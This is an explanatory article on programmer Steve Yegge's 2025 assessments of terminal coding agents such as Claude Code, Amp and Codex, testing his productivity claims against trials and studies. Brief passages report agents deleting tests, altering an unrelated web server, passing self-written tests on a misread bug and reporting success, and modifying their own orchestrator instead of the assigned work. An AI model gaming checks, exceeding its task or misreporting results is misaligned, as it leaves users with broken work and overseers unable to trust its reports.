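# Steve Yegge on Claude Code and other terminal coding agents

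## Who is Steve Yegge, and what kind of tool was he judging?

Steve Yegge is an American programmer and essayist who spent 2025 telling other programmers to stop writing code by hand. He recommended they use coding agents, programs that let an AI model read a body of code, change it and test the changes with little help from a person. Claude Code, the agent that won him over, is made by the AI company Anthropic and runs in a terminal, a window where the user types text commands. In March 2025, after using it for a couple of days, he wrote that it made the AI assistants in code editors, including his own employer's, feel antiquated. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the post on his weblog.

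Yegge had worked on tools for programmers long before language models could write code. By his own account, he joined Amazon in December 1998, left in 2005, and went to Google, where he started Grok, a searchable map of how parts of the company's code refer to one another. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Amazon, Google and Vibe Coding with Steve Yegge* gives the two stints as seven and thirteen years. He then worked at Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, and spent some time running Wyvern, an online game he has worked on for thirty years. He later tested agents on the game's old code.

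He also has a reputation for very long, very funny essays. In 2007 the blogger Jeff Atwood described Yegge's "I-hope-you-have-an-hour-to-kill writing", a line that Willison saved. Yegge recounts in *Steve's Press* that an internal Google memo he wrote about software platforms became public in October 2011, and that dozens of outlets covered it, including the Wall Street Journal. He announced his new job at Sourcegraph in 2022 with a six-episode Star Wars parody, *Steve Yegge Joins as Head of Engineering*. His main essay on coding agents, *Revenge of the junior developer*, has the same style, and in it he gives his address as "Exaggeration Central". He mixes figures and deadlines with jokes and rarely makes clear which parts are serious.

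Sourcegraph sells code search to large companies. Yegge ran its engineering until February 2024, then left management to program again and helped build Cody. Real Python's *Sourcegraph Cody* describes Cody as an assistant inside a code editor that offers chat and autocomplete and uses Sourcegraph's search. According to Ball in *Joy and Curiosity 65*, some of Yegge's colleagues began work on a coding agent called Amp in February 2025 and released it in May. Yegge used Amp heavily and praised it in public, though his career page lists only Cody as something he helped build. So for most of 2025 he was judging his employer's competitors.

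Yegge says he left Sourcegraph in October 2025 because the Amp team split from the company that month. The split became public only on 2 December, the date of Adler's *A note from Dan* (2025) on Sourcegraph's site. Insiders may have known about it two months early, or Yegge may misremember the month. Either way, he was still employed there in September, when the organizers of a Las Vegas conference billed him as an engineer at Sourcegraph.

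### Four kinds of help

Yegge sorted AI coding tools roughly by how much of the typing and fetching they leave to the person.

Code completion leaves nearly all of the work to the programmer. The tool guesses the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts the guess or keeps typing. Companies tracked the share of suggestions that programmers kept, called the completion acceptance rate. Yegge thought anyone still watching that number in 2025 was out of date, and he classed completion with ordinary programming as a manual way of working.

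In chat coding, the programmer describes what they want, the model writes the code, and the programmer tries it and reports back. Yegge had been promoting this since 2024 as CHOP, or chat-oriented programming. Willison (2024) described it as a style in which a model types most of the code under a programmer's direction, and noted that Yegge, who was working on Cody, was "hardly an unbiased source". Yegge thought models had only just become good enough for it. In his autumn 2025 talk *Beyond the IDE*, Yegge (2025) said more specifically that chat became practical once a model could reliably edit a thousand-line file.

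The third kind is the IDE assistant, an AI helper used inside an integrated development environment (IDE), which is a program for writing, browsing and debugging code, such as IntelliJ or VS Code. Well-known examples in early 2025 were Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. The label describes where the assistant is used, and a single assistant can offer both completion and chat. In the March essay, Yegge classed the whole group as chat because he thought its more advanced users worked that way.

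The last kind of tool is the coding agent. In March he named two, Claude Code and the open-source Aider. In June, on Changelog's *Adventures in babysitting coding agents*, he told the podcast hosts that three big ones, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amp, "actually work for you". He also mentioned two open-source agents, Roo and Cline.

Yegge tended not to separate what an agent does from the terminal it runs in. The distinction hardly mattered when he wrote the March essay because, he said, the new agents ran only in terminals. But in the same essay he predicted that agents would soon move into IDEs, and by late May Amp came both as a terminal command and as a VS Code extension. Anthropic now also offers Claude Code in a desktop app, in editors and on the web, and its *How Claude Code works* describes the underlying loop as identical in all of them. Some of what Yegge credited to leaving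 the editor may therefore come from the agent itself, wherever it runs.

### What he meant by vibe coding

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in early February 2025, and many programmers took it to mean accepting whatever the model produces without reading it. The veteran programmer Kent Beck still used it that way in December, in a passage that Willison reposted, when he praised junior developers who used AI with care and said they were *not* vibe coding.

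Yegge uses "vibe coding" in a much wider sense. "It's vibe coding if you didn't write it by hand", he wrote in March, and he would check the result more closely for software that customers rely on than for a prototype. He expected the "turn your brain off" version to survive for prototypes and fun projects. He and the researcher Gene Kim put the wide definition into their book, *Vibe Coding*, and Kim repeated it on stage in Yegge and Kim's *2026* (2025), describing vibe coding as anything where a person doesn't type in the code.

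On this definition, a programmer using an agent is vibe coding whether they read every line of its output or none. That makes the term nearly useless for telling careful work from careless work, which is what most of Yegge's critics wanted it for. He wasn't perfectly consistent either. A few paragraphs after giving the wide definition, he called vibe coding a whimsical name for chat-based coding, but later in the same essay he insisted that it covers agents too. By June he had a narrower term for what he was recommending. *The brute squad*, on Sourcegraph's blog, defines "agentic coding" as vibe coding with autonomous agents.

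### One bug ticket, step by step

Yegge's example of an agent at work begins with a ticket in JIRA, a program many companies use to track bugs and tasks. The user gives the agent only the ticket's number and an instruction to fix the problem.

The agent first has to get the ticket. It may look on the user's machine for JIRA's command-line tool, or ask whether it can download one. Failing that, it may write a throwaway program to fetch the ticket, which Yegge said he saw agents do fairly often. It then searches and reads the code to find the cause of the bug. Before using each tool it stops to ask the user's permission, which Yegge called one of the biggest slowdowns at the time. Once it has found the bug, it proposes a fix, writes tests for it, and runs them. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which makes another change, and the tests run again. This continues until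 the tests pass or the agent gets stuck. Yegge added that it also stops if the user runs out of money, since the user pays for all the text the model reads and writes.

Claude Code's approach to search was relatively new. Earlier assistants often relied on retrieval-augmented generation, in which separate software picks out material that looks relevant and gives it to the model. Yegge said in Las Vegas that Claude Code mostly did without this. It used grep, a decades-old command that finds a given string of text in files, and searched the disk much as a person would.

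Anthropic's current guide divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. The permission step has changed the most since Yegge wrote. Recent versions of Claude Code default to an automatic mode, in which a second program, a classifier, screens most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Users can still choose the behavior he described in March 2025, in which Claude Code asks for permission before every file edit and command.

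The last step calls for caution. In the ticket example, the agent decides it has finished when its code passes tests it wrote itself. If it has misread the bug, it can write a test for the wrong thing, pass it, and report success.

With an agent, the person mostly stops carrying text between the model and the computer. In chat coding, Yegge told the Las Vegas audience, "you're in the middle of the loop". The model suggests a command, and the person runs it, copies the output back, pastes the new code into the right file, and waits for the next command. An agent does all of that itself, and also finds the relevant files, types the fix and writes the tests. In March Yegge said that, cost aside, the only practical difference from chat was that an agent can take on a much larger piece of work before it needs to come back to the person.

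The person still has to choose that piece of work, and in early 2025 it had to be fairly small. Yegge warned that an agent told to fix *all* the user's tickets would attempt the whole job and make almost no progress. Someone also has to notice when the agent goes wrong. In June he described the remaining routine as repeatedly asking for a change, reviewing the diffs (listings of which lines changed) and testing the output.

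### The model and the harness

Yegge's comparisons are hard to follow without separating the two parts of a coding agent, the model and the harness. The model is the trained system that takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools and manages what it sees. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* also includes the prompts, the stored state and the control of the agent's loop in the harness. Claude Code and Amp are both harnesses.

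Different harnesses can run the same model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 (*Introducing Claude 4*, 2025), and the Amp team then made it Amp's primary model. Later that year they switched to its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Amp, *Now Using Claude Sonnet 4.5*). So when Yegge compared Amp with Claude Code that summer, both may have been sending his requests to the same Anthropic model. If so, any difference he noticed came from the harness or from luck. Yegge wasn't always sure which model he was using. He told the Changelog hosts that an overnight job he gave to Amp was running Claude 4, "I think Sonnet; it might be Opus" (Opus is the larger model in that family).

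Comparisons across time have the opposite problem, because both the tools and the models inside them changed between Yegge's March and June essays. He kept a private set of about seven problems that the earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had failed to solve. Several involved changing two programs that communicate over a network, which seemed slightly beyond it. When he tried the first of the seven on Claude 4, it succeeded at once. One problem is a tiny sample, but it tested the model, so the success shouldn't be credited to the terminal.

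How much the harness contributes was open to dispute even inside Sourcegraph. Geoffrey Huntley, an engineer on the Amp team, argued in *How to build a coding agent* that Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Code, Copilot and Amp are all a small number of lines of code running in a loop, and that most of their capability comes from the model. If he is right, the gap Yegge saw between Claude Code and Cursor in March 2025 had to come from a few design choices about how the loop ran and how often it stopped for the user, or from a difference in the models. Competitors can also easily copy design choices of that kind.

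### The 2025 record

Yegge's assessments are scattered over blog posts, talks and podcasts. These are the main ones from 2025:

- **9 March:** the short post on Claude Code, dated by the day on which Willison quoted it.
- **March:** *Revenge of the junior developer*, on Sourcegraph's blog. It was out by the 24th, when a news podcast covered it in Changelog's *Revenge of the junior developer* (2025).
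- **June:** *The brute squad*, on the same blog.
- **6 June:** the interview on the podcast Changelog & Friends.
- **12 August:** a debate with Nathan Sobo, who runs the code editor company Zed, in Zed's *The Death of the IDE?* (2025).
- **September:** *Beyond the IDE*, at the Enterprise Technology Leadership Summit in Las Vegas.
- **Autumn:** *2026: The Year the IDE Died*, with Gene Kim, at the AI Engineer Code Summit in New York.
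- **26 December:** a podcast interview from the New York summit, Latent Space's *Steve Yegge's Vibe Coding Manifesto* (2025).

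## Why did he see terminal agents as a break with earlier tools, and were his numbers right?

In June 2025, Yegge admitted on Sourcegraph's blog that he had scoffed when he first heard about coding from a terminal that January. By 9 March he was writing that Claude Code had been "absolutely ruthless in chewing through legacy bugs" and was "like a wood chipper fueled by dollars". In the same post, which Willison saved, he complained that Claude Code was "clunky as hell", couldn't handle images or other media, and was hard to juggle with other tools, but he said none of that mattered.

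Gene Kim, Yegge's co-author, started using Claude Code on the same day as Yegge and described the experience for IT Revolution (2025). "I literally couldn't sleep", Yegge told him the next morning. He was excited to have a tool that could fix thirty years of bugs in his online game.

Soon afterwards the two men recorded a session in which Yegge used Claude Code to convert a 20-year-old, 2,500-line administration script from Ruby to Kotlin. They had tried the same job by chat two months earlier and given up after 90 minutes. This time, in a little over an hour, Claude Code converted some of the hardest parts, including the commands that manage the game's databases. Kim doesn't say that it finished the script.

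This is the closest Yegge's early evidence comes to a controlled comparison, since the same people attempted the same task twice. But they knew the problem better the second time, and the model may well have changed too. Yegge later told Software Engineering Daily that his turning point in early 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code together. Kim doesn't mention trying the chat version again with a newer model.

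Kim's own two days were mixed. In under half an hour he fixed a dialog box that had annoyed him for four years. On another task, Claude Code started changing a web server that had nothing to do with his request. It also left some of his error handling nested six or seven levels deep, and it never found out why his program wouldn't deploy.

### Six waves, five times each

In *Revenge of the junior developer*, Yegge placed the new agents in a sequence of six overlapping waves of programming. He wrote that each wave from chat onwards is "conservatively about 5x as productive as the previous wave", and would probably reach 10x if the next one didn't overtake it first. The last two waves, still to come, were the "agent cluster", in which one programmer runs many agents at once, and the "fleet", in which the programmer runs a hundred or more, with other agents supervising them.

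The third column below shows his factors of five multiplied together. The fourth shows the gains he promised later in the same essay, in a section for finance staff.

| Wave | His date | Implied multiple of hand coding | Gain he told finance staff to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 2022 | 1 | |
| Completions | 2023 | about 1 (he counts it as manual) | |
| Chat | 2024 | 5 | |
| Coding agents | first half of 2025 | 25 | 2, with two agents |
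| Agent clusters | second half of 2025 | 125 | about 5 |
| Agent fleets | 2026 | 625 | no figure |

Yegge explained the jump from chat to agents by saying that the person stops being the bottleneck for "90-99% of the work". If the person still sets the pace for 10% of a job, the job can go at most ten times faster, however fast the agent is. At 1%, it can go at most a hundred times faster. So a fivefold gain over chat on a well-chosen task isn't absurd.

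The two right-hand columns are much harder to reconcile. Perhaps the 25 applies to coding alone and the doubling to everything a programmer does. If coding takes up half the job, making only that half 25 times faster makes the whole job about 1.9 times faster, which is close to Yegge's doubling. But he doesn't make this argument, and it fails for the next wave. Coding 125 times faster would still not quite double the output, and he promised five times. It seems likelier that the factors of five were a rough impression and that he was more careful with figures someone might put in a budget.

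"Step change" is a fair summary of how he saw the tools, but he expected the pressure on programmers to build gradually. He told the Changelog hosts that it wouldn't be "like a step function". He also wrote in March that agents could handle only "modestly small-ish to medium-esque tasks", got badly stuck, needed careful guidance at all times, and might be "nigh-unusable for most devs today". When the hosts asked in June what an ordinary programmer at an insurance company should do, he called agents "too raw" for real work and suggested practising in spare time. If most programmers could barely use these tools, the figure of 25 can only have described a few skilled people on suitable tasks.

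### What an agent costs

Yegge put the cost of running one agent at $10 to $12 an hour. Kim's bill of $80 for six or seven hours of work is roughly in line with that, though the daily totals in his post add up to only $42.

At Yegge's rate, a full day with one agent costs $80 to $100. One company had told him it was considering $25 per developer per day, which it thought was generous. Five agents at $10 an hour cost $50 an hour, or $100,000 a year for each programmer over about 2,000 working hours. He halved this to $50,000 for the first year because people would take time to learn. He thought fleets of agents would cost thousands of dollars a day.

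Yegge's arithmetic is fine, but it leaves out the cost of the programmer's attention. He valued an agent at about one junior developer if someone kept it mostly busy for eight to ten hours a day, and that person also has to be paid.

Still, the financial case for agents did not depend on his fivefold productivity estimates. One agent at $10 an hour costs about $20,000 a year, so it could be worth much less than a junior developer and still pay for itself. By June he was hearing from companies that thought $100 to $300 a day was worth spending even if their programmers became only 50% more productive.

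### Ten times the pull requests

In June Yegge cited a figure from outside his own work, writing that programmers who had taken up agents were sending pull requests "at a rate 10x higher than their peers". He conceded that reviewers were rejecting more of the AI-written ones, but said the accepted ones still far exceeded the output of people using IDEs, including Cursor and Windsurf. He did not name a company or give a rejection rate.

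Yegge told what appears to be the same story more loosely on Changelog, this time citing a director of developer productivity at one big, unnamed company. He said "I don't know what his exact numbers are" and supposed "arbitrarily" that 10% of the engineers had become five to ten times as productive. The director had told him that these engineers submitted "double digits more PRs per unit time", which could mean ten times as many pull requests, ten extra ones a month, or 10% more.

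Even a real tenfold difference would be hard to interpret. The first people to switch may already have been the most prolific, and programmers can split one change into several pull requests without doing more work. The rejection rate is also missing. If reviewers accept 90% of ordinary pull requests but 45% of pull requests from agents, ten times as many submissions produce five times as many accepted changes, and reviewers have ten times as much to read.

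Counting only accepted requests doesn't necessarily help. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined 2,019 public pull requests from developers who used Claude Code. The developers had merged 95% of these requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A company that requires review would be stricter, so the rejection rate at Yegge's unnamed company matters even more.

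Some companies were treating each developer's spending on tokens as a sign of how well they were doing with AI. Yegge liked the idea but admitted that it assumed tokens equal productivity, and wrote, "We don't have any data to back this up yet".

### What the trials found

In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial with a very different result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each. The 16 programmers in the trial supplied the tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still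 believed it had cut it by 20%.

The trial only partly tested what Yegge was recommending. Participants could use any AI tool, but mostly chose Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor already included an agent that could search files, edit them, run commands and try again, so the trial didn't test only chat or completion. But *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that participants used it interactively rather than leaving it to work alone. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they weren't sure they had used agents at all in the early weeks.

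Only 44% of participants had used Cursor before. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked 38% faster. This is only one person's result, but it fits Yegge's warning that agents take months to learn.

Yegge could fairly reply that METR had tested the kind of tool he was telling people to abandon. The participants' mistaken beliefs are a bigger problem for him, because much of his evidence in 2025 was a programmer's feeling of going faster, usually his own. The programmers in METR's study had the same feeling, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

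METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source programmers. Ten people from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because AI enthusiasts were staying out of the trial. Some refused to do half their work without AI, especially after the pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial couldn't measure the gains on those tasks, which were the tenfold gains Yegge was talking about.

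To study such cases, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as a soft upper bound, partly because people give agents jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. The person with the largest saving ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. A sample of seven people proves little, but this is the best support here for Yegge's insistence on running several agents at once.

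Other self-reported gains from the same period are smaller than his. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

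### Testing the waves

The closest test of the wave model is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which combines the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) to 1.4 times the level without AI. Adding interactive agents raised it to 2.4 times that level, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 2.8 times. Moving from autocomplete to interactive agents therefore multiplied commits by about 1.7, and autonomous agents multiplied them by another 1.2.

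The categories don't match Yegge's exactly. MIT Sloan describes interactive agents as editing code in real time alongside the developer, and autonomous ones as working on an assigned task without oversight. Claude Code as he first used it, stopping for permission at every step, seems closer to the interactive kind. The figures are also averages, and a few experts may have gained far more. But no step comes near a fivefold gain, and the effect shrinks as code turns into products, from a 180% gain in commits to a 50% gain in the number of projects.

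Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, came closer to testing his comparison between agents and AI editors. They followed open-source projects that adopted agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. Monthly commits rose by 36% in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, but by only 3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, where developers had already been using an AI editor. This seems to contradict Yegge, who expected the large gain to come when people stopped using their editors. However, the projects with AI editors were larger and busier, and some may already have been using the agents built into those editors.

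Agents inside editors can raise output without a terminal. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study of organisations using Cursor, in which weekly code merges rose by 39% after Cursor made its agent the default.

The increase in code also brought problems. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, measures of code complexity rose by 35% in the projects new to AI and 43% in the others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review that shares its title with Yegge and Kim's book, cites records from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. In those records, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. Yegge had partly expected this, writing in June that once coding stopped being the bottleneck, the bottlenecks would move elsewhere in the company.

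### November 2025

Many programmers date the break later than Yegge did. The software writer Martin Fowler puts it in November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) calls Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code "a key moment", and also credits OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He thinks the Christmas holiday helped by giving people who had been too busy a couple of weeks to experiment. Cursor's Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, describes the same two models as "step-change advances", though Cursor sells access to such models.

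Yegge partly agrees. In early 2026 he named Opus 4.5 as the next big turning point after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and said people were realising that models no longer needed to get any smarter. If Fowler is right, Yegge spotted a promising design in March 2025, but it didn't work for large numbers of people until a better model arrived eight months later. METR's first trial ended in June 2025, before that model arrived, so it provides limited evidence about later tools.

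### The forecasts

Yegge predicted that by the third quarter of 2025, chat coding would for many people be "a dire fallback of last resort", for when they couldn't afford agents. He expected fleets of agents to arrive "by early 2026 at the latest". Near the end of the essay, he acknowledged that everything might take six months longer.

The chat forecast failed by his own account, even with the extra six months. In early 2026 he guessed that 10% to 20% of developers used Claude Code, and said that "most people use chat". In April, in a post that Willison quoted, he divided the industry into 20% agentic power users, 20% outright refusers and 60% still using "Cursor or equivalent chat tool". Cursor had offered an agent since November 2024, so some of the people he counted as chat users were probably running agents.

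The April post caused a row because Yegge said Google had the same split. His source was a friend who had been a tech director there for about 20 years. Addy Osmani, replying on Google's behalf, said more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false". A week later Yegge said that Googlers from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously to back him up.

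Osmani's figure of 40,000 doesn't settle the dispute, because it includes anyone who tries an agent once a week, power user or not, and he didn't say how many engineers Google has. Yegge's claim relies on sources nobody else can question.

Yegge also predicted that by the end of 2025 a software engineer's job would involve little direct coding. In a June post on Sourcegraph's blog, he cited Anthropic as an early example because a friend there had told him its engineers rarely used their IDEs any more. He called this "just one data point", and it came from the company that makes Claude Code. In February 2026 METR put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4%. That figure excludes other agents, so it understates how much code AI was writing by then.

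Fleets of agents did appear roughly when Yegge predicted. By early 2026 he had built an orchestrator, Gas Town, which he said couldn't have launched without Opus 4.5. In August he wrote that he had only used it to build itself, and that it had "effectively burned down" after a later model kept modifying Gas Town instead of doing real work. Ordinary users were slower to adopt agents that manage other agents. Cursor reports that on 29 June 2026, 81% of its power users were using subagents, helpers that a main agent starts for part of a job, compared with 15% of its typical users.

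## How did he rank Claude Code against Cursor, Codex and Amp?

In June 2025 Yegge put Claude Code, Codex and Amp in the top rank of coding agents. In *The brute squad*, on Sourcegraph's blog, he also had "high hopes" for the open-source Cline and Roo Code, and he placed Cursor and Windsurf a step below.

He explained the gap with characters from the film *The Princess Bride*. Someone who codes by hand is Vizzini, who is clever but weak. Cursor or Windsurf turns that person into Inigo Montoya, a fast and skilful fighter. A coding agent turns them into the giant Fezzik, but with Inigo's speed and Vizzini's brains. Someone running four or five agents is a "Brute Squad".

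Yegge judged the tools by how much work each one gets done while its user does something else. He told the Changelog hosts that his agents were writing code during the interview, and that he hoped eventually to play video games while four of them worked. He thought Cursor still left too much of the work to the programmer.

He applied this test unevenly. Cursor had offered an agent since the previous November, and Cline and Roo Code both ran inside VS Code, which he said he no longer opened. Roo Code also needed a lot of attention. Beck (2025) complained in *My Augmented Coding Tools As Of 16 May 2025* that it kept asking permission to do things like read a file, and wrote that he felt "like a rat earning pellets".

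By September, Yegge was judging tools partly by whether they ran in the terminal. He told his Las Vegas audience that anything other than Claude Code, Amp or Codex was "a bad tool". He then allowed that Google's and Amazon's command-line agents might qualify, but insisted on "an agentic in-terminal coding experience". This requirement excluded Cline and Roo Code, however much they could do unattended.

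### Why he switched to Amp

Yegge said he was happy with Claude Code until Amp got better for him. He wanted an agent to be "invisible", but found Claude Code "paranoid" and "finicky". Sometimes it stopped because it supposedly couldn't write to his file system. Codex crashed on him, though he thought it might have improved. In the essay he called Amp the more reliable workhorse, and wrote that even a 2% difference in "Annoyance Factor" can gradually push people towards one tool.

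In the same interview he said he had started bypassing all permission checks. Those checks were the main way Claude Code interrupted people, so it isn't clear what was still getting in his way. Perhaps he was remembering how it behaved before he turned them off.

He also found Amp more fun. Its users could share their threads (conversations with the agent) and compete on leaderboards. Amp (2026) ended public threads in June 2026 but still allowed sharing within a team.

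Yegge didn't recommend Amp to everybody. Sourcegraph aimed it at companies, which want security and auditing controls. He told people coding at home to use Cline and warned that they couldn't afford to work the way he did.

Yegge's complaints about interruptions are fairly good evidence about the harnesses, since the harness controls when an agent stops for permission. But his preference for Amp over Claude Code can't show which model is best, because both ran Claude. The crashes in Codex can't show this either, because they were a fault in OpenAI's program, and OpenAI's model may still have written better code.

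His claim that Amp was more reliable is weaker evidence, because he didn't report giving the agents the same tasks. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test that ran one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks, with success rates from 68% to 88%. That is a difference of five tasks, 17 against 22, and the best and worst of eight would usually differ by chance even if the harnesses were equally good. Composio, which ran the test, sells tools for agents.

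Amp's team came to think the harness mattered much less. In *The Coding Agent Is Dead* (2026), they argued that the newest models could get good results in nearly any agent, "as long as it mostly gets out of the way". Yegge had originally wanted something close to this from Amp.

He still ran a script every morning to update the other agents, because any of them could get stuck. He advised people to have at least two, ideally Codex and one of the others, so that they could switch between an OpenAI model and Claude. He said a different model would sometimes "blast through the problem", and he couldn't predict which model would solve which problem.

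This is probably good advice, but it doesn't show that the second model was better at the problem. Switching agents also starts a new session, without the failed attempts from the old one. Yegge knew that long sessions confuse agents and recommended starting new conversations often. Some of these rescues might have worked just as well with the same model in a new session. The Amp team nevertheless added a second model to the product in July 2025, as an "oracle" tool for review and analysis that ran on OpenAI's o3.

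### Working for Sourcegraph

Yegge told the Changelog hosts that working for Sourcegraph wasn't the reason he used Amp. He had been willing to criticise the company's products in the March post that Willison quoted, which counted its assistant Cody among the antiquated tools ("yeah, ours too").

That admission was less damaging than it looks, because Sourcegraph was already working on a successor. On 6 March, three days before his post, the Amp team released the first episode of a podcast about building it. By June Sourcegraph had a product in the category he favoured. He ended his essay by praising Claude Code and Codex, then adding, "Or you could just use Amp." He also told Changelog that the interview was "an attempt at the messaging", the message being that programming was moving towards agents.

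After leaving Sourcegraph, Yegge still praised Amp, but he no longer used it as his main tool. In *The Future of Coding Agents* (January 2026), he called it "a luxury Rolls-Royce coding agent". In August 2025, while Sourcegraph employed him, he was running five to ten copies of Amp at once. By his New York talk with Kim that autumn, he was using Claude Code 14 hours a day. Models and prices also changed over those months, so the switch doesn't prove that his job determined his choice.

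He seems to genuinely like Amp, but his ranking of the top three deserves little weight. His broader claim that agents had overtaken IDE assistants is less suspect, because he first made it when Sourcegraph wasn't selling an agent.

Beck's May 2025 review is a useful comparison, although he also had a commercial tie. He disclosed that Augment Code, one of the assistants he reviewed, sponsored his newsletter. He mocked Claude Code for running in a terminal ("What's next, clacking teletype noises?") but found it "a bit better than others". He also complained that it kept producing code he didn't want. He was infuriated that Augment kept deleting tests, though he didn't blame Augment, which used Claude underneath. Cursor behaved similarly.

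Beck also put Claude Code ahead, but only slightly, whereas Yegge considered it a different class of tool. Beck didn't cover Amp, which had opened to everyone only the day before. He advised, "Don't lock in", because he saw the tools' relative performance change from day to day.

An outside user who shared Yegge's preference for Amp ranked Claude Code second in notes on hamel.dev. That user preferred Amp's VS Code extension to its terminal version, partly because of a handy code review tool, which counts somewhat against Yegge's larger claim that programmers no longer needed an IDE.

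### Was the IDE dying?

Yegge opened the Changelog interview by announcing "the death of the IDE". Apart from his friend at Anthropic, his main evidence was his own new computer. In the June essay, he said he had installed IntelliJ and VS Code on it, set them up with his keys and preferences, and "promptly never opened them again". But in the interview, he said he had realised while coding that he hadn't installed them yet.

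He may have been talking about two machines, or he may have installed the IDEs between the two accounts. More importantly, in both accounts he wrote code for some time without an IDE. But this is an anecdote about one unusually enthusiastic programmer, and he told it inconsistently.

Yegge still used a text editor, Emacs, which dates from the 1970s. He used it to switch between the terminal sessions in which his agents ran, and described it to Changelog as "my new IDE, but not for writing code". Jerod Santo, one of the hosts, expected IDEs to shift towards managing multiple agents.

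Zed's Nathan Sobo made a similar case for rebuilding the IDE in his August debate with Yegge, saying "The IDE is dead. Long live the IDE". He wanted several people and agents to work together in the same editor, with the AI as much a collaborator as another person.

Sobo also described a problem that terminals don't solve. He reviewed a lot of the code he produced with AI, but admitted that he didn't understand it as well as code he had written himself. He thought existing tools for displaying changes couldn't cope well with the amount of code agents produce, and suggested using AI to summarise it. Although Sobo sells a tool for reading code, programmers do need a good one as long as they have to read code.

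Yegge and Sobo disagreed less than the title of the debate suggests. Yegge objected to how IDEs work internally, arguing that an AI needs to be able to do everything for its user without waiting for somebody to write a plugin. But he conceded that IDEs are good at wrapping other tools, and that developers could repurpose the rich platform underneath. He also had a "laundry list" of daily chores with agents that he wished an IDE would help with.

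Cursor moved in the direction they described. It released version 3 on 2 April 2026, and Henry (2026) complained on its forum that day about getting a major update with no explanation. Cursor's announcement describes an interface built from scratch around agents, which can run in parallel on the user's machine or in the cloud. The cloud agents produce demos and screenshots for the user to check. Users can switch back to the IDE or keep both open, according to the Cursor changelog. InfoQ (2026) called the IDE's new role "a fallback". Amplifying's *Cursor* also lists command-line, web and mobile versions.

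On 5 February 2026, the Amp team announced in *Episode 10* (2026) that they were ending their editor extension, and they later set its shutdown for 5 March. They argued that an editor sidebar restricts models that can keep working unattended. They kept the terminal version, but only "for now", and compared it to a ladder that they might not need once they had climbed it.

Amp's later releases support this. It gained web and mobile versions, and since September its Mac app has let people run agents on their own machines without keeping a terminal open. In June it added a way to review changes, and in September it added a feature that shows the files that explain a change first. This is close to the help with reading code that Sobo had asked for.

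Other companies kept building for the editor. Kilo Code's *Amp Code Is Killing Their VS Code Extension* promises to keep its own extension "because that's where developers work", and claims more than 700,000 downloads. Kilo Code is a rival promoting its own product, but Yegge also estimated in April 2026 that 60% of the industry still used Cursor or something like it.

Yegge was right that the code editor would stop being the main window in some leading tools, but calling this its "death" was an exaggeration. He made the terminal a requirement in September 2025, but it too now looks like a temporary place for agents.

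### Why Claude Code "ain't it"

Yegge had begun to think so himself. In the same Las Vegas talk, he said that coding agents were too hard for most developers and that the next kind of tool would probably go "back to a UI". In New York he told the audience that "Claude Code ain't it" and that the industry should stop building command-line interfaces. He wanted a visual interface that wasn't a traditional IDE, and thought the furthest along was Replit, which sells a tool for building apps by describing them.

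He compared Claude Code to an electric drill or saw. A skilled person can do precise work with one, but without training you can "cut your foot off". The next step would resemble a CNC machine, which holds the drill and moves it precisely to coordinates the operator supplies. The programming equivalent would be an orchestrator, software that assigns work to several agents and supervises them.

The simplest of his three arguments for orchestrators was that another model could do most of his work supervising agents. Much of what he told them was routine, such as to review the code, fix what the review found, fix the tests and review the code again, and often he just typed "Continue".

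His second argument was about the context window, which he compared to a diver's oxygen tank. An agent exploring a large codebase uses up its context, and a bigger window only postpones the problem. He proposed using separate agents to plan, write, review, test and merge the code.

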